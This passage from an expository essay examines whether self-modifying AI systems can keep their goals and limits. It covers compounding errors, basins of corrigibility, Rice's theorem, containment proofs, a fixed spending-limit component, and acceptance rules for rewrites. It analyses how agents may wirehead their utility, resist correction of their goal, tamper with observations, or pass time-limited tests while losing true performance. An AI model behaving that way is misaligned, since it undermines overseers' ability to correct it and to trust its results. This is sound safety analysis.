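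Scrivens's result seems less damaging to Wu and colleagues' rule than it first appears, because it assumes that the gate gets no more evidence about the millionth change than about the first. Wu and colleagues find a similar limit when the evidence in each test is bounded, but a gate that gathers more evidence for later changes can avoid this limit. Their formula suggests that the amount of evidence needn't grow very fast. Gathering more evidence helps only if it keeps separating good changes from bad ones, which is a reasonable assumption for an average score but a doubtful one for a goal that nobody can measure directly.

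*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar conclusions for agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model. Its rule accepts a change only if the gains on tasks the agent used to fail outweigh the largest loss the change might cause on tasks the agent used to manage. The paper proves that if the error bounds for all steps fit within one overall budget, the guaranteed gains add up, again without assuming independence. An agent that already does nearly everything right can't keep making guaranteed gains, because the possible improvements are too small to outweigh the possible losses. If the mix of tasks shifts over time, the shift must be subtracted from the guaranteed total.

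Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, set a looser limit on risk so that agents can accept more improvements. They limit the expected share of accepted updates that are bad, whereas Wu and colleagues limit the chance of accepting any bad update. Across three benchmarks and two language models, a rule that accepted every apparent gain accepted inferior updates 45.6% of the time, and their rule cut this to 2.8%. Their rule also achieved better final scores than the stricter statistical rules.

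Limiting the average share of accepted updates that are bad is probably the better choice for improving an agent's performance, but it could be disastrous for keeping a goal. A limit of 5% allows an average of up to 50 bad updates among a thousand accepted ones, and one may be enough to lose the goal for good. The rule also counts an update as bad only if it loses more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a hundred updates that each lose 0.9 points would all count as acceptable, even though together they would lose 90 points. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on medical prediction software that calls this kind of decline bio-creep.

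### Designs that pull errors back

Small losses add up like this only if nothing reverses them. Suppose the wholesaler records how far the planner's weight for each pharmacy has moved from its original value. Each night, the program first removes a tenth of any existing deviation, and then learning moves the weight by at most 0.01. A deviation of *x* one night is therefore at most 0.9*x* + 0.01 the next.

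A deviation of 0.1 or less can then never grow past 0.1, since 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.1. This makes "the deviation is at most 0.1" an invariant, proved by the same kind of induction as for the even counter. If a program starts with no deviation, its deviation is at most 0.065 after ten nights and can approach 0.1 but never pass it. If it starts at 0.5, its deviation falls to 0.24 or less in ten nights and to about 0.1 in fifty. Without the nightly correction, errors in the same direction could add up to 10 million over a billion nights.

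This limit does not depend on the number of steps, whereas a constant risk of failure at each step keeps adding up. If each step multiplies the deviation by *c* and adds at most *b*, the deviation settles at or below *b*/(1 − *c*). A weaker pull makes this limit much higher. With *b* = 0.01, the limit is 1 when *c* = 0.99 and 10 when *c* = 0.999. The pull also works against useful learning, since this rule prevents the planner from moving a weight by 0.3 even when it has good reason to.

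A contraction mapping is a rule that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Under fairly general conditions, applying it repeatedly leads from any starting point toward the same final point. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, Goertzel (2008) proposed using the theory of repeated, partly random contraction mappings to study goal drift, but cautioned that the mathematics did not prove anything. One commenter, Nick Tarleton, objected that any extra goal a system trades off against being helpful will make it less helpful.

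In the 2024 paper on metagoals, Goertzel makes the proposal more definite by adding a metagoal to the system's ordinary goals. The system aims to modify itself so that each change in its goals is at most *c* times the size of the previous one, where *c* is below 1. If the first change has size 0.01 and *c* is 0.9, all the changes together can't exceed 0.1. In other versions, the metagoal and the system's measure of the difference between goals may also change, provided that those changes shrink too. In moderated goal evolution, the system steers the pace of change towards a chosen target instead of zero, so even a slow pace can eventually take its goals arbitrarily far from where they began.

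Goertzel expects random disturbances to keep the changes from dying out completely, so the system would settle into a small, steady tremor, like a damped spring that is repeatedly kicked. This seems to require more than the metagoal provides. A spring has a resting point, but the metagoal compares each goal only with the one before it, so nothing pulls the system back to its original goal. For example, two systems that start with different goals and never change them both satisfy the metagoal perfectly, but they never move closer together. Suppose random disturbances shift a system's goal by about 0.01 per step. If the system also loses a tenth of its deviation at each step, it will typically be about 0.02 from its original goal. Without that pull, it will typically be about 10 away after a million steps. A designer who wants the original goal to last should therefore measure deviations from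 that goal.

Goertzel presents the argument as semi-formal and aims to make stability more likely, not to guarantee it. The paper lists ways the approach could fail. The system might put too little effort into the metagoal, or learn to work around it. The distance measure might miss the part of the goal that is drifting. There might also be several resting points, sudden jumps, or rare catastrophes large enough to outweigh the ordinary pull towards stability.

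### Basins and jumps

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has a related idea about corrigibility, where an agent is corrigible if it helps its overseers find and fix its mistakes. He argues that an agent can do this before it understands its overseers perfectly. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes a passage in which he reasons that even an agent with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences knows that the overseer would want the next agent to share them, so it will prefer to build an agent that does. A roughly corrigible system would become more corrigible over time, and designers could aim for a broad region instead of a single exact point.

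Such a region is a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which a process moves towards the same end state, as rain anywhere in a valley runs down to the same river. In the wholesaler's case, a planner inside the basin might give the silent pharmacy too little weight, but it would notice that the silence was odd and ask about it. The answer would also improve how the planner handles the next silent pharmacy.

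*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract way of thinking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find its faults and fix them while the system refrains from interfering. If that is right, much of the pull towards the centre comes from the engineers and is limited by their ability to find problems. An agent's own wish to be corrected would add to the pull, but the agent could be wrong about what its overseers want without either side noticing.

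Both proposals handle small errors far better than the billion-modifications argument suggests, but neither can handle an error large enough to leave the basin. Suppose that at each step a planner's deviation shrinks by a tenth if it is below 1 but grows by a tenth if it is above 1, because the planner has stopped responding to complaints. If each step also adds an error of up to 0.01, a deviation that starts near zero never exceeds 0.1, however many steps the planner takes. But if a single bad rewrite moves the deviation to 2, it reaches about 235 fifty steps later, even without any small errors.

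If the pull worked everywhere, the planner's deviation would fall back under 0.2 within 28 steps of the same jump. But in a system that can rewrite itself, a rewrite can also change the pull. One rewrite might delete Goertzel's metagoal, and another might teach Christiano's agent to treat corrections as noise. After either change, nothing would pull the system back.

The compounding argument therefore still applies to jumps. If each change has a chance *q* of throwing the system out of the basin permanently, the chance that it stays inside for *n* changes is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For *q* = 10⁻⁹ and a billion changes, this is 37% again. Robust design still helps a good deal, because *q* covers only the large errors and may be far smaller than the chance of any error. But the design can't keep *q* small by itself.

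Bridge engineers can often rule out jumps, because a slightly heavier load bends a beam slightly more, and a generous margin covers the difference. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks this continuity. It fails on particular combinations of events, and designers often have no measurable stress to leave a margin against. If a rewrite changes one "less than" sign in the planner to "greater than", the planner will pick the latest deliveries instead of the earliest. The size of a rewrite's effect can't be judged from how much code it changes, so a designer has to find out what each rewrite does to keep jumps rare.

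## Choosing a design whose behaviour can be proved

It is sometimes possible to prove what each rewrite will do, even though no general method can predict the behaviour of every program. People often raise that limit as an objection to proofs about self-modifying systems. The limit is a real theorem, but it does not rule out proofs about particular programs, including those designed to make their behaviour provable.

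### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Any such decider would be wrong about a program that runs the decider on its own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever".

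In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to behaviour in general. The function a program computes may be partial, meaning that the program runs forever on some inputs. Let *P* be a set of functions that programs can compute, such as those that never output 7. *P* is trivial if it contains all such functions or none. By Rice's theorem, if *P* is not trivial, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the function it computes belongs to *P* and always finish with the correct answer.

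The proof turns a decider for *P* into a decider for halting:

1. Take the empty function, which gives no output for any input, and suppose it lies outside *P*. (If it lies inside, apply the argument to the functions outside *P*.)
2. Since *P* is not trivial, it contains some function *q*.
3. To learn whether a program *M* stops on input *w*, write a new program that first runs *M* on *w*, ignores the result, and then computes *q* of its own input.
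4. If *M* stops on *w*, the new program computes *q*, which is in *P*. If *M* never stops, the new program never reaches *q*, so it computes the empty function, which is not in *P*.

Anyone who could decide membership of *P* could therefore solve the halting problem.

Some short programs are this hard to judge. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds a number that isn't the sum of two primes. The safe stays shut forever only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when the paper appeared in November 2026.

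But Rice's theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses that it doesn't stop anyone from proving a property of a particular program. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and keeps adding 2 is provably always even. The theorem also covers only the function a program computes, so it is still possible to check whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines, or whether it stops within five steps on a given input. Nor does the theorem rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". A checker that approves only programs containing no payment instruction will never approve one that overspends, though it will also fail to approve many harmless programs.

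### Waser's dilemma

Mark Waser and Yudkowsky also discussed this objection in the exchange that contains the billion-modifications argument. Waser argued that a system can have unbounded learning or provable properties, but not both. Yudkowsky replied that designers don't have to handle arbitrary programs and can choose the special cases where proof is possible. The text of the exchange comes from Waser's own account.

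Waser's claim doesn't follow from Rice's theorem. The theorem doesn't mention learning, and it rules out only a general procedure for deciding how programs behave, whereas Waser's claim is about every individual system, so one counterexample refutes it. A program could store every customer order it has ever seen, on a disk that somebody keeps extending, and use them to improve its forecasts of demand. If it rounds each forecast to the nearest even number before printing it, its output is provably always even, although its learning has no fixed bound.

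Waser's point is strongest as a question about whether a learner capable enough to be worth building can be proved to have a property worth proving. Yudkowsky's reply allows designers to look for such a learner, but it doesn't show that they will find one.

### A spending limit for any planner

Suppose the wholesaler lets the delivery program buy fuel and pay tolls from a fund of £500. The planner may rewrite itself in any way. But only one small component can send instructions to the bank, and the planner can't alter that component or the numbers stored in it.

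```
balance = 50000                  # pence
spent = 0
to pay(recipient, amount):       # one request at a time
    if amount is not a whole number: refuse and stop
    if amount < 1: refuse and stop
    if amount > balance: refuse and stop
    balance = balance - amount
    spent = spent + amount
    send amount to recipient
    report "paid"
```

The wholesaler wants to know that total spending never exceeds 50,000 pence. As with the counter that never reached 7, it helps to prove something stronger, that the balance is never negative and that balance plus spending always equals 50,000. Both statements are true at the start. A refused request changes neither number. An accepted request is for at least 1 and at most the current balance, so the new balance is still zero or more. The amount taken from the balance is added to spending, so their sum doesn't change. Both statements hold after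 every request, so spending can't exceed 50,000.

The proof treats the planner only as a source of requests, which nobody has to predict. The planner can therefore be a lookup table, a neural network or a program that waits for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and it can be replaced every night. "Never spends more than £500" is a non-trivial property of programs in general, so no procedure can recognise every program that has it. But every program that consists of a planner plus this component has the property, so it is trivial within that class.

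Ten lines are few enough to examine one by one, and small mistakes in them would matter. Without the check for amounts below 1, a request to pay minus a million pence would raise the balance by a million pence. If the component handled two requests at once, both could pass the balance check before either reduced the balance. Because the component reduces the balance before it sends the money, a power cut between the two steps can leave the wholesaler with less to spend than it should have, but never more.

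The wholesaler could instead write "never spend more than £500" into the planner's instructions, but this would only make overspending less likely. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that a prompt shifts an agent built on a language model towards permitted actions but does not prevent it from taking a forbidden one. The component, by contrast, rules out overspending as long as the assumptions hold.

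### Which properties suit this treatment

Spending limits work well because an overspend happens at a definite moment and a simple sum shows when it is about to happen. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, makes this precise for a component that must allow or block each action before it takes effect and can't undo it afterwards. The component must block every violation of a rule and never interfere with a sequence of actions that obeys it. Ray proves that it can do this exactly when every violation becomes final at some definite point and the component can tell from the record so far whether the next action would reach that point.

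Most of the rules below adapt Ray's examples to the wholesaler.

| Rule | Can a fixed component guarantee it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to one supplier stay under a daily cap | Yes | It needs only a running total and a trusted clock |
| The program sends nothing after the owner withdraws access | Yes | It needs only a record of the withdrawal |
| No email gives personal details to an unapproved address | Only partly | Something has to recognise personal details, and it will make mistakes |
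| Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation | No | At no definite point is it too late for the confirmation |
| Every order arrives by 11:00 | No | Blocking actions can't make a van arrive |
| The program acts well | No | Nobody has an exact test for it |

The component cannot enforce the confirmation rule, even though the rule sounds as mechanical as the spending cap. If it allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop one that would have been confirmed. A designer can often replace such a rule with an enforceable one, such as "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". Pérez-Acle similarly advises people who write rules that a finite record can show that a program called an audit routine before writing any data, but cannot show that the program will never do something.

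Any guarantee about personal details is probabilistic, because the component that checks for them relies on a fallible judge, which will miss some violations and block some harmless emails. Ray shows that for any tolerated rate of misses, there is a lowest rate of false alarms achievable with the same information. The analysis assumes that blocking an email doesn't change what the agent tries next.

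"Acts well" is unsuitable mainly because it isn't an exact statement that can be proved. If a component enforced some crude substitute, the proof would cover only the substitute. Whether an action is good also depends on effects that the component can't observe, and sometimes doing nothing is the wrong choice.

### Can a superintelligence be contained?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) draw much larger conclusions from the halting problem. They ask whether any procedure could decide if running a given program on a given input will harm humans. Such a procedure would solve the halting problem. For any program *T* and input *I*, one can build a program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then carries out a harmful act. This program does harm exactly if *T* stops on *I*, so deciding whether it does harm also decides whether *T* stops.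 To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that its input can be as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

The proof is correct, but it uses a strict definition of "containment", under which a control strategy must stop the machine when it would do harm and allow it to act otherwise. A strategy that blocks some harmless acts doesn't qualify, even if it never allows a harmful one. The wholesaler's component fails this test because it would refuse a harmless payment of £501. Alfonseca and colleagues expect that, even in the best case, there will be a small rate of error in deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is compatible with a checker that errs only by blocking harmless acts.

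Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied the following month in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They point out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers study particular programs and can write them so that proofs are easier. The researchers respond to the assumption about simulating any program by saying that designers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. They also acknowledge that complex programs may remain unpredictable in practice, and that this could be a great source of risk.

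The point about particular programs seems to refute any claim that safety proofs are impossible. The suggestion about subroutines is harder to apply today, because language-model agents routinely write and run new code, and a self-modifying system does so by definition. But the spending example suggests that designers don't have to follow the suggestion, since a planner can run any subroutine if all its payments still have to pass through a fixed component.

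CSER's researchers also say that it takes deliberate effort to write a program that is unpredictable in principle. Pérez-Acle's simulations support this for programs chosen at random. About 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs performed a forbidden operation, and watching each program for 128 steps was enough to catch all those known to do so. But for any checker that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that it can't approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety from that checker and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound checker can't issue the certificate, so the program never performs the operation. A system that searches for rewrites that will pass a check may come to resemble these programs more than random ones.

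Fox objects to Alfonseca and colleagues on different grounds. Rice's theorem covers what a program computes, but whether a program is intelligent, moral or contained probably also depends on how it does the computation. For example, a self-driving bus that has one second to avoid a crash can't deliberate for an hour and still count as moral. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether such traits are decidable.

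That is right about Rice's theorem, but it does little to show that a general test for containment is possible. As Fox acknowledges, a trait can depend on how a program works and still be undecidable. One example is "has an even number of lines and never overspends". Anyone who could decide this for every program could also decide "never overspends", by adding a blank line to any program with an odd number of lines. Alfonseca and colleagues also prove their result about harm from the halting problem, without relying on Rice's theorem.

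The distinction is more useful to a designer who gets to choose the program. The designer can put every payment instruction inside one component and check that none sits elsewhere, because this is a fact about the program's structure. The limit on spending then follows from that structure. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that "we would be toast" if somebody handed us a highly intelligent machine to control, but that designers decide what goes into the machines they build. Fox adds that many modern deep-learning models are black boxes, and worries that if greater accuracy makes models harder to interpret, the powerful machines of the future may as well have come from outer space.

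### Building only from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose instead to start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, and to combine them only by operations that provably preserve it. This gives infinitely many systems, all of which have the property. The proof uses induction, as it did for the counter, but over the steps by which someone builds the system.

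Melo and colleagues also want every system to be certain to halt. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each input. A judging function could in principle approve or reject the network's output for every possible input, but an input of just 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, and testing a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. They therefore suggest using the judging function as a filter that checks each output as the network produces it, with the system replacing any rejected output with a harmless one. The spending component works in the same way, and the filter shares its weakness for a property like "acts well". Melo and colleagues concede that the main difficulty is defining the judging function.

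The guarantee can fail when a language model runs in a loop, acting on its own output, because the model may never finish and the filter may never receive an output to check. The proposed remedy is to force the system into a final state after a limited number of steps. This seems unnecessary for a prohibition, since a planner that never finishes never requests a payment. The limit matters when the wholesaler needs an answer, such as a set of routes by six in the morning.

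Limiting how long each response takes isn't enough to make arbitrary systems checkable if they can run forever. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) consider robots that run forever but always respond within a fixed number of instructions. Such a robot can stand idle while it runs a few steps of another program in each cycle, then start to misbehave if that program ever stops. *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* proves a version of Rice's theorem for these robots, which says that under mild conditions no algorithm can decide from a robot's program whether it will always have a given non-trivial property, such as behaving ethically.

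A time limit on the whole run makes the question decidable, because one can run the program for that long. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must take roughly the full time limit on some programs, so checking beforehand is no faster in the worst case than a trial run in a sandbox. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts if the answer arrives in time.

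Some existing systems avoid this problem by not trying to judge every program. The eBPF verifier, which protects an operating system's kernel, admits only extension programs it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program must also supply a machine-checkable proof that it is safe. Both approaches reject some safe programs, but users can often rewrite a rejected program so that it passes.

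### Systems that never stop changing

This leaves open what happens when the program being examined keeps changing. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can stay certified.

The argument starts with a rule that turns every program into its successor. Let *P* be a property of the kind Rice's theorem covers, and suppose that the empty function lacks it. Gumbau Mezquita makes three further assumptions:

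- What a successor does depends only on what its predecessor did, and not on how its predecessor's code was written.
- The successor of a program that computes the empty function also lacks *P*.
- At least one program that has *P* has a successor that lacks it.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next modification will preserve its status (having *P* or lacking it). The proof applies Rice's theorem a second time, because preserving that status at the next modification is itself a non-trivial property of behaviour.

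This theorem is correct, but the conclusion about systems that have stopped changing doesn't follow from it, even if all the assumptions hold. Let *P* be "answers every input, and never with 7", and let each successor add 2 to its predecessor's answer. A program that never answers has a successor that never answers, so both lack *P*. A program that always answers 5 has *P*, but its successor always answers 7 and so lacks *P*. The assumptions therefore hold, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification preserves its status.

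A program that always answers 0 could have a successor that always answers 2, followed by one that always answers 4, and so on. The behaviour changes with each successor, but a short induction proves that none of them will ever answer 7. Like Waser, Gumbau Mezquita wrongly treats the lack of a general test for all systems as a lack of proofs about each one.

If the designer restricts the permitted changes, the theorem may not apply. When every permitted change preserves *P*, no program that has *P* can have a successor that lacks it, so the third assumption is false. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for systems limited to a small, fixed set of transformations, and says that they lose some capacity for self-improvement. But the set doesn't have to be small. The delivery program can replace its planner with any program and still keep its spending limit. It gives up only improvements that would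 change the ten lines, the numbers they store or the route to the bank.

Limits of this kind may reduce performance only slightly, if at all. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that language-model agents completed more tasks on one benchmark when fixed checks were applied to their actions. The checks blocked actions that would have silently corrupted the records and made the task impossible to finish.

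Proving something about the goal itself is much harder. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that machines meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change can't be restricted in that way. They are too pessimistic about spending limits, which hold for any planner, but they seem largely right about goals, at least for now. To prove that the planner will always try to get medicine to the pharmacies by 11:00, the designer would have to reason about what is inside the planner, and nobody knows how to do that for a large neural network.

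Part of Waser's claim therefore holds. It is possible to prove that a capable learner will stay within a limit on its actions, but nobody has shown that it is possible to prove what the learner is trying to achieve. The wholesaler can be sure that the program will never spend more than £500, but has no comparable proof that it will spend the money on deliveries.

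## Setting the rule for accepting a change

The payment component works no matter what the planner does, but meeting the 11:00 deadline depends on how each nightly rewrite changes the planner. The acceptance rule could be to judge each rewrite by the program's present goal, to adopt whatever scores better on a test, or to adopt only rewrites that come with a checked proof.

### Judging a change by the present goal

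A capable system may judge changes by its present goal without being told to. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the standard argument. A change that makes a system faster will help it for the rest of its existence, but a change that subtly alters its goal will do harm for just as long, judged by its present goal. For example, a random mutation or an arsonist's suggestion might give a system that loves books the goal of burning them. A system that can foresee this will try to state its goal explicitly and protect it.

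Yudkowsky's pill example makes a similar point about a single choice. Omohundro claims more broadly that nearly every sufficiently powerful system will end up with an explicit utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and will guard it. He reasons that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up anywhere better. This gives a system a good reason to remove inconsistencies it notices. It doesn't show that today's neural networks have a utility function to protect, and a network that mixes its goal with its other knowledge may be unable to identify which weights to guard.

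Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because the utility function is itself stored somewhere in the world:

- The goal might refer to its own stored copy, as in "maximise the time for which my stored utility function equals zero".
- Storing the function might be so expensive that the system deletes parts it never expects to use.
- A system might add a taste for retaliation to its goals and show this to its rivals, so that they don't dare attack it.

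A later version of the argument, *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), adds cases in which someone else puts pressure on the system. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one might give up part of its goal to avoid destruction. The paper calls such situations rare and artificial, but the second kind may be quite common, because any owner who can switch a system off can offer it a choice between changing its goal and being shut down.

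### Three ways to value the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's argument into theorems and found that it holds only for agents that value the future in a particular way. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and the policy it will follow at the next step. A policy is a rule that picks an action based on everything that has happened so far. In another version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead. The agent can make any modification at any time.

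Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts each successive step by another factor of γ. If γ is 0.9 and every step yields 1, the total utility is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

Suppose the delivery program's utility function gives 1 for each day on which every order arrives by 11:00 and 0 for any other day. The program succeeds on 80% of days, so its future is worth 8. It then considers a rewrite that replaces this utility function with one that gives 1 whatever happens. After the rewrite, it would have no reason to deliver on time, and every order would arrive by 11:00 on perhaps 10% of days. Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions, which would give this rewrite very different values.

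| Value function | Utility function used to score the future | Policy assumed to act | Value without the rewrite | Value with the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | The present one | The future one | 8 | 1 |

The hedonistic program adopts the rewrite because its new goal will be perfectly met afterwards. The ignorant program is indifferent because it scores the future by punctuality but doesn't account for the change in its later actions, so it might adopt the rewrite by accident. Only the realistic program both predicts that the vans will be late and scores that outcome by its current goal, so it rejects the rewrite.

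The paper's example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it submit a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. A hedonistic program would use the command and might then act only to survive and keep receiving that utility. Everitt and colleagues warn that agents built to maximise their utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, have an incentive to do this.

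For the realistic agent, they prove, again by induction, that every later policy acts as well as possible by the first utility function. The first policy is optimal by assumption. Choosing a successor is one of a policy's actions, and a successor that would act badly after some possible observation would lower the expected total utility. If the policy at some step is optimal, it doesn't choose such a successor, so the next policy is optimal as well. Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, whereas this theorem covers every optimal policy, even one that chooses arbitrarily between equally good modifications.

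The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The agent must start out optimal and know exactly what each modification does. Neither its utility nor its observations may depend on whether it has modified itself. The theorem covers only situations the agent reaches, so a successor could still be one that would behave badly in others. It wouldn't have protected the delivery program, which adopted the rounding error without knowing what the change would do.

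Even when the assumptions hold, the agent might tamper with what it observes. The realistic chess program won't rewrite its utility function, but the theorem doesn't rule out the program altering the chessboard software to report false wins.

The rule also preserves mistakes in the goal. If the wholesaler typed the wrong deadline, a realistic program will resist a correction. If the program is supposed to learn its goal gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar routes usually lowers its expected score. An owner who wants to be able to change the goal therefore shouldn't rely on this rule alone.

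### Agents that are nearly optimal

No real agent always picks the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents whose expected total utility, judged from the first step, is at most a small amount ε below the best possible.

The difficulty comes from discounting. A loss of δ at step *t* counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the first step, so an agent can be within ε of the best at the first step and still lose ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step *t*. This possible loss grows exponentially with *t* until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the most the agent could lose. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the loss can eventually reach 100.

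| Steps already taken | Largest expected loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 1.5 |
| 900 | 85 |
| 917 or more | 100 |

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come very close to these limits. A line of successors could do their job perfectly for 917 steps and then never do anything useful again. Valued from the first step, the loss is slightly less than 0.01, so the agent counts as nearly optimal. If each step is a day, the collapse comes after two and a half years. With γ at 0.999, it can't come until about 11,500 steps have passed.

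This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate. Part of the contrast with agents that can't modify themselves seems to come from the definitions. A fixed program could also contain an instruction to stop working on day 918, but the comparison excludes such a program because it requires the fixed agent to be within ε of the best in every situation. The self-modifying agent need only be within ε at the start. The result shows that near-optimality doesn't automatically pass to successors, but it doesn't show that rewriting causes the damage. In practice, an agent that discounts the future has little reason to protect its goal in the distant future, even if its owner cares a great deal about that future.

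Limited knowledge, by contrast, causes a loss that stays bounded. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε at each step, it can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 out of 100 with the same numbers. This limit doesn't grow because the agent keeps choosing successors that are optimal by the same slightly wrong goal. Tětek and colleagues prove similar results for agents with inaccurate beliefs about the world and for agents that discount too heavily.

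A loss that doesn't grow can still be large from the outset. In one construction, a single bad observation reduces all future utility to zero. The agent misjudges the chance of this observation by only one percentage point, but loses about two-thirds of the attainable value. Self-modification doesn't increase this loss.

### Adopting whatever scores better

An agent that can't foresee what a rewrite will do can still test it. A test suite, an automated reviewer or a network trained to score outputs can serve as the acceptance rule, provided that it eventually returns a yes or a no. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows how much to expect from such automatic rules.

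The paper starts with a very simple true score. A program scores 1 if it stops on the input 0 and outputs 1, and otherwise it scores 0. An acceptance rule that always finishes compares the current program with a candidate. A sound and complete rule would accept exactly the candidates with a higher true score. The paper proves that no such rule exists, by building a candidate that defeats any given rule:

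1. Take a current program that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Write a candidate that first runs the acceptance rule on the current program and the candidate itself.
3. If the rule accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0. If the rule rejects it, the candidate outputs 1.

If the rule accepts the candidate, the candidate is no improvement, so the rule isn't sound. If the rule rejects it, the candidate is an improvement, so the rule isn't complete. A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code, as this candidate must. The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and can take at least two values.

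By the paper's own account, this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. The paper adds an explicit candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted, and an account of which changes to the rule would help, though most of the obvious ones don't.

Instead of requiring the rule to judge every candidate, a designer could require it only to find some improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. This is also impossible in general, even if the rule can read the program that writes the list. The list could contain one candidate that outputs 0 if the rule picks it and 1 if it doesn't, followed by endless copies of the current program. Picking that candidate makes it worthless, and picking a copy or nothing misses an improvement.

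Adding randomness to the rule doesn't help either. If a randomized rule always finishes and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time, a deterministic program could try every possible sequence of coin tosses and return the more probable answer. That program would be both sound and complete, which is impossible. A rule with a memory doesn't work either, because for every state of the memory there is a candidate on which the rule fails in that state.

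Keeping the rule secret has some practical value, because a proposer that can't see the rule's code can't use it to build the defeating candidate, though that candidate still exists. Secrecy also weakens over time, since every acceptance or rejection gives the proposer information about the rule. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that consults a human, because a human isn't a program of the required kind, but that doesn't show human judgment would be reliable.

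Like Rice's theorem, these results concern all possible cases, so a useful rule may still make no mistakes on the proposals it actually receives.

### Limits on time and proposals

The guarantees hold again if the designer sets three limits in advance: how long each candidate may run, how many proposals the rule will consider, and how long the proposer may take to produce each one. The rule can then run every candidate up to the time limit and pick the first that scores higher than the current program. It always finishes and never picks a candidate that fails to raise the time-limited score. If the proposals arrive in time and at least one would raise that score, the rule will find an improvement. The limits can differ between decisions, as long as the rule can calculate them beforehand.

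The self-referential candidate no longer works, because it has to run the acceptance rule as part of its own calculation. The rule may run each candidate for the full time limit, so running the rule takes longer than that limit. The candidate therefore runs out of time and scores 0.

But the guarantees now concern only the time-limited score, which counts the tasks a program gets right within the time limit. The true score counts the tasks it eventually gets right. *The Self-Improvement Problem* constructs a chain of updates that raise the time-limited score while lowering the true one. The original program gets all 2*k* tasks right, but always too late. Each update makes the program fast on one slow task and wrong on another. If *k* is 3, there are six tasks, and three updates raise the time-limited score from 0 to 3 while lowering the true score from 6 to 3.

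| Program | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | None | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 1, 2, 3 | None | 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 3 |

The rule accepts all three updates, and each one does raise the test score. In general, the test score rises from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*. Nobody is trying to fool the rule, and no candidate refers to itself. An error budget wouldn't help, because the test measures its score exactly, without random error.

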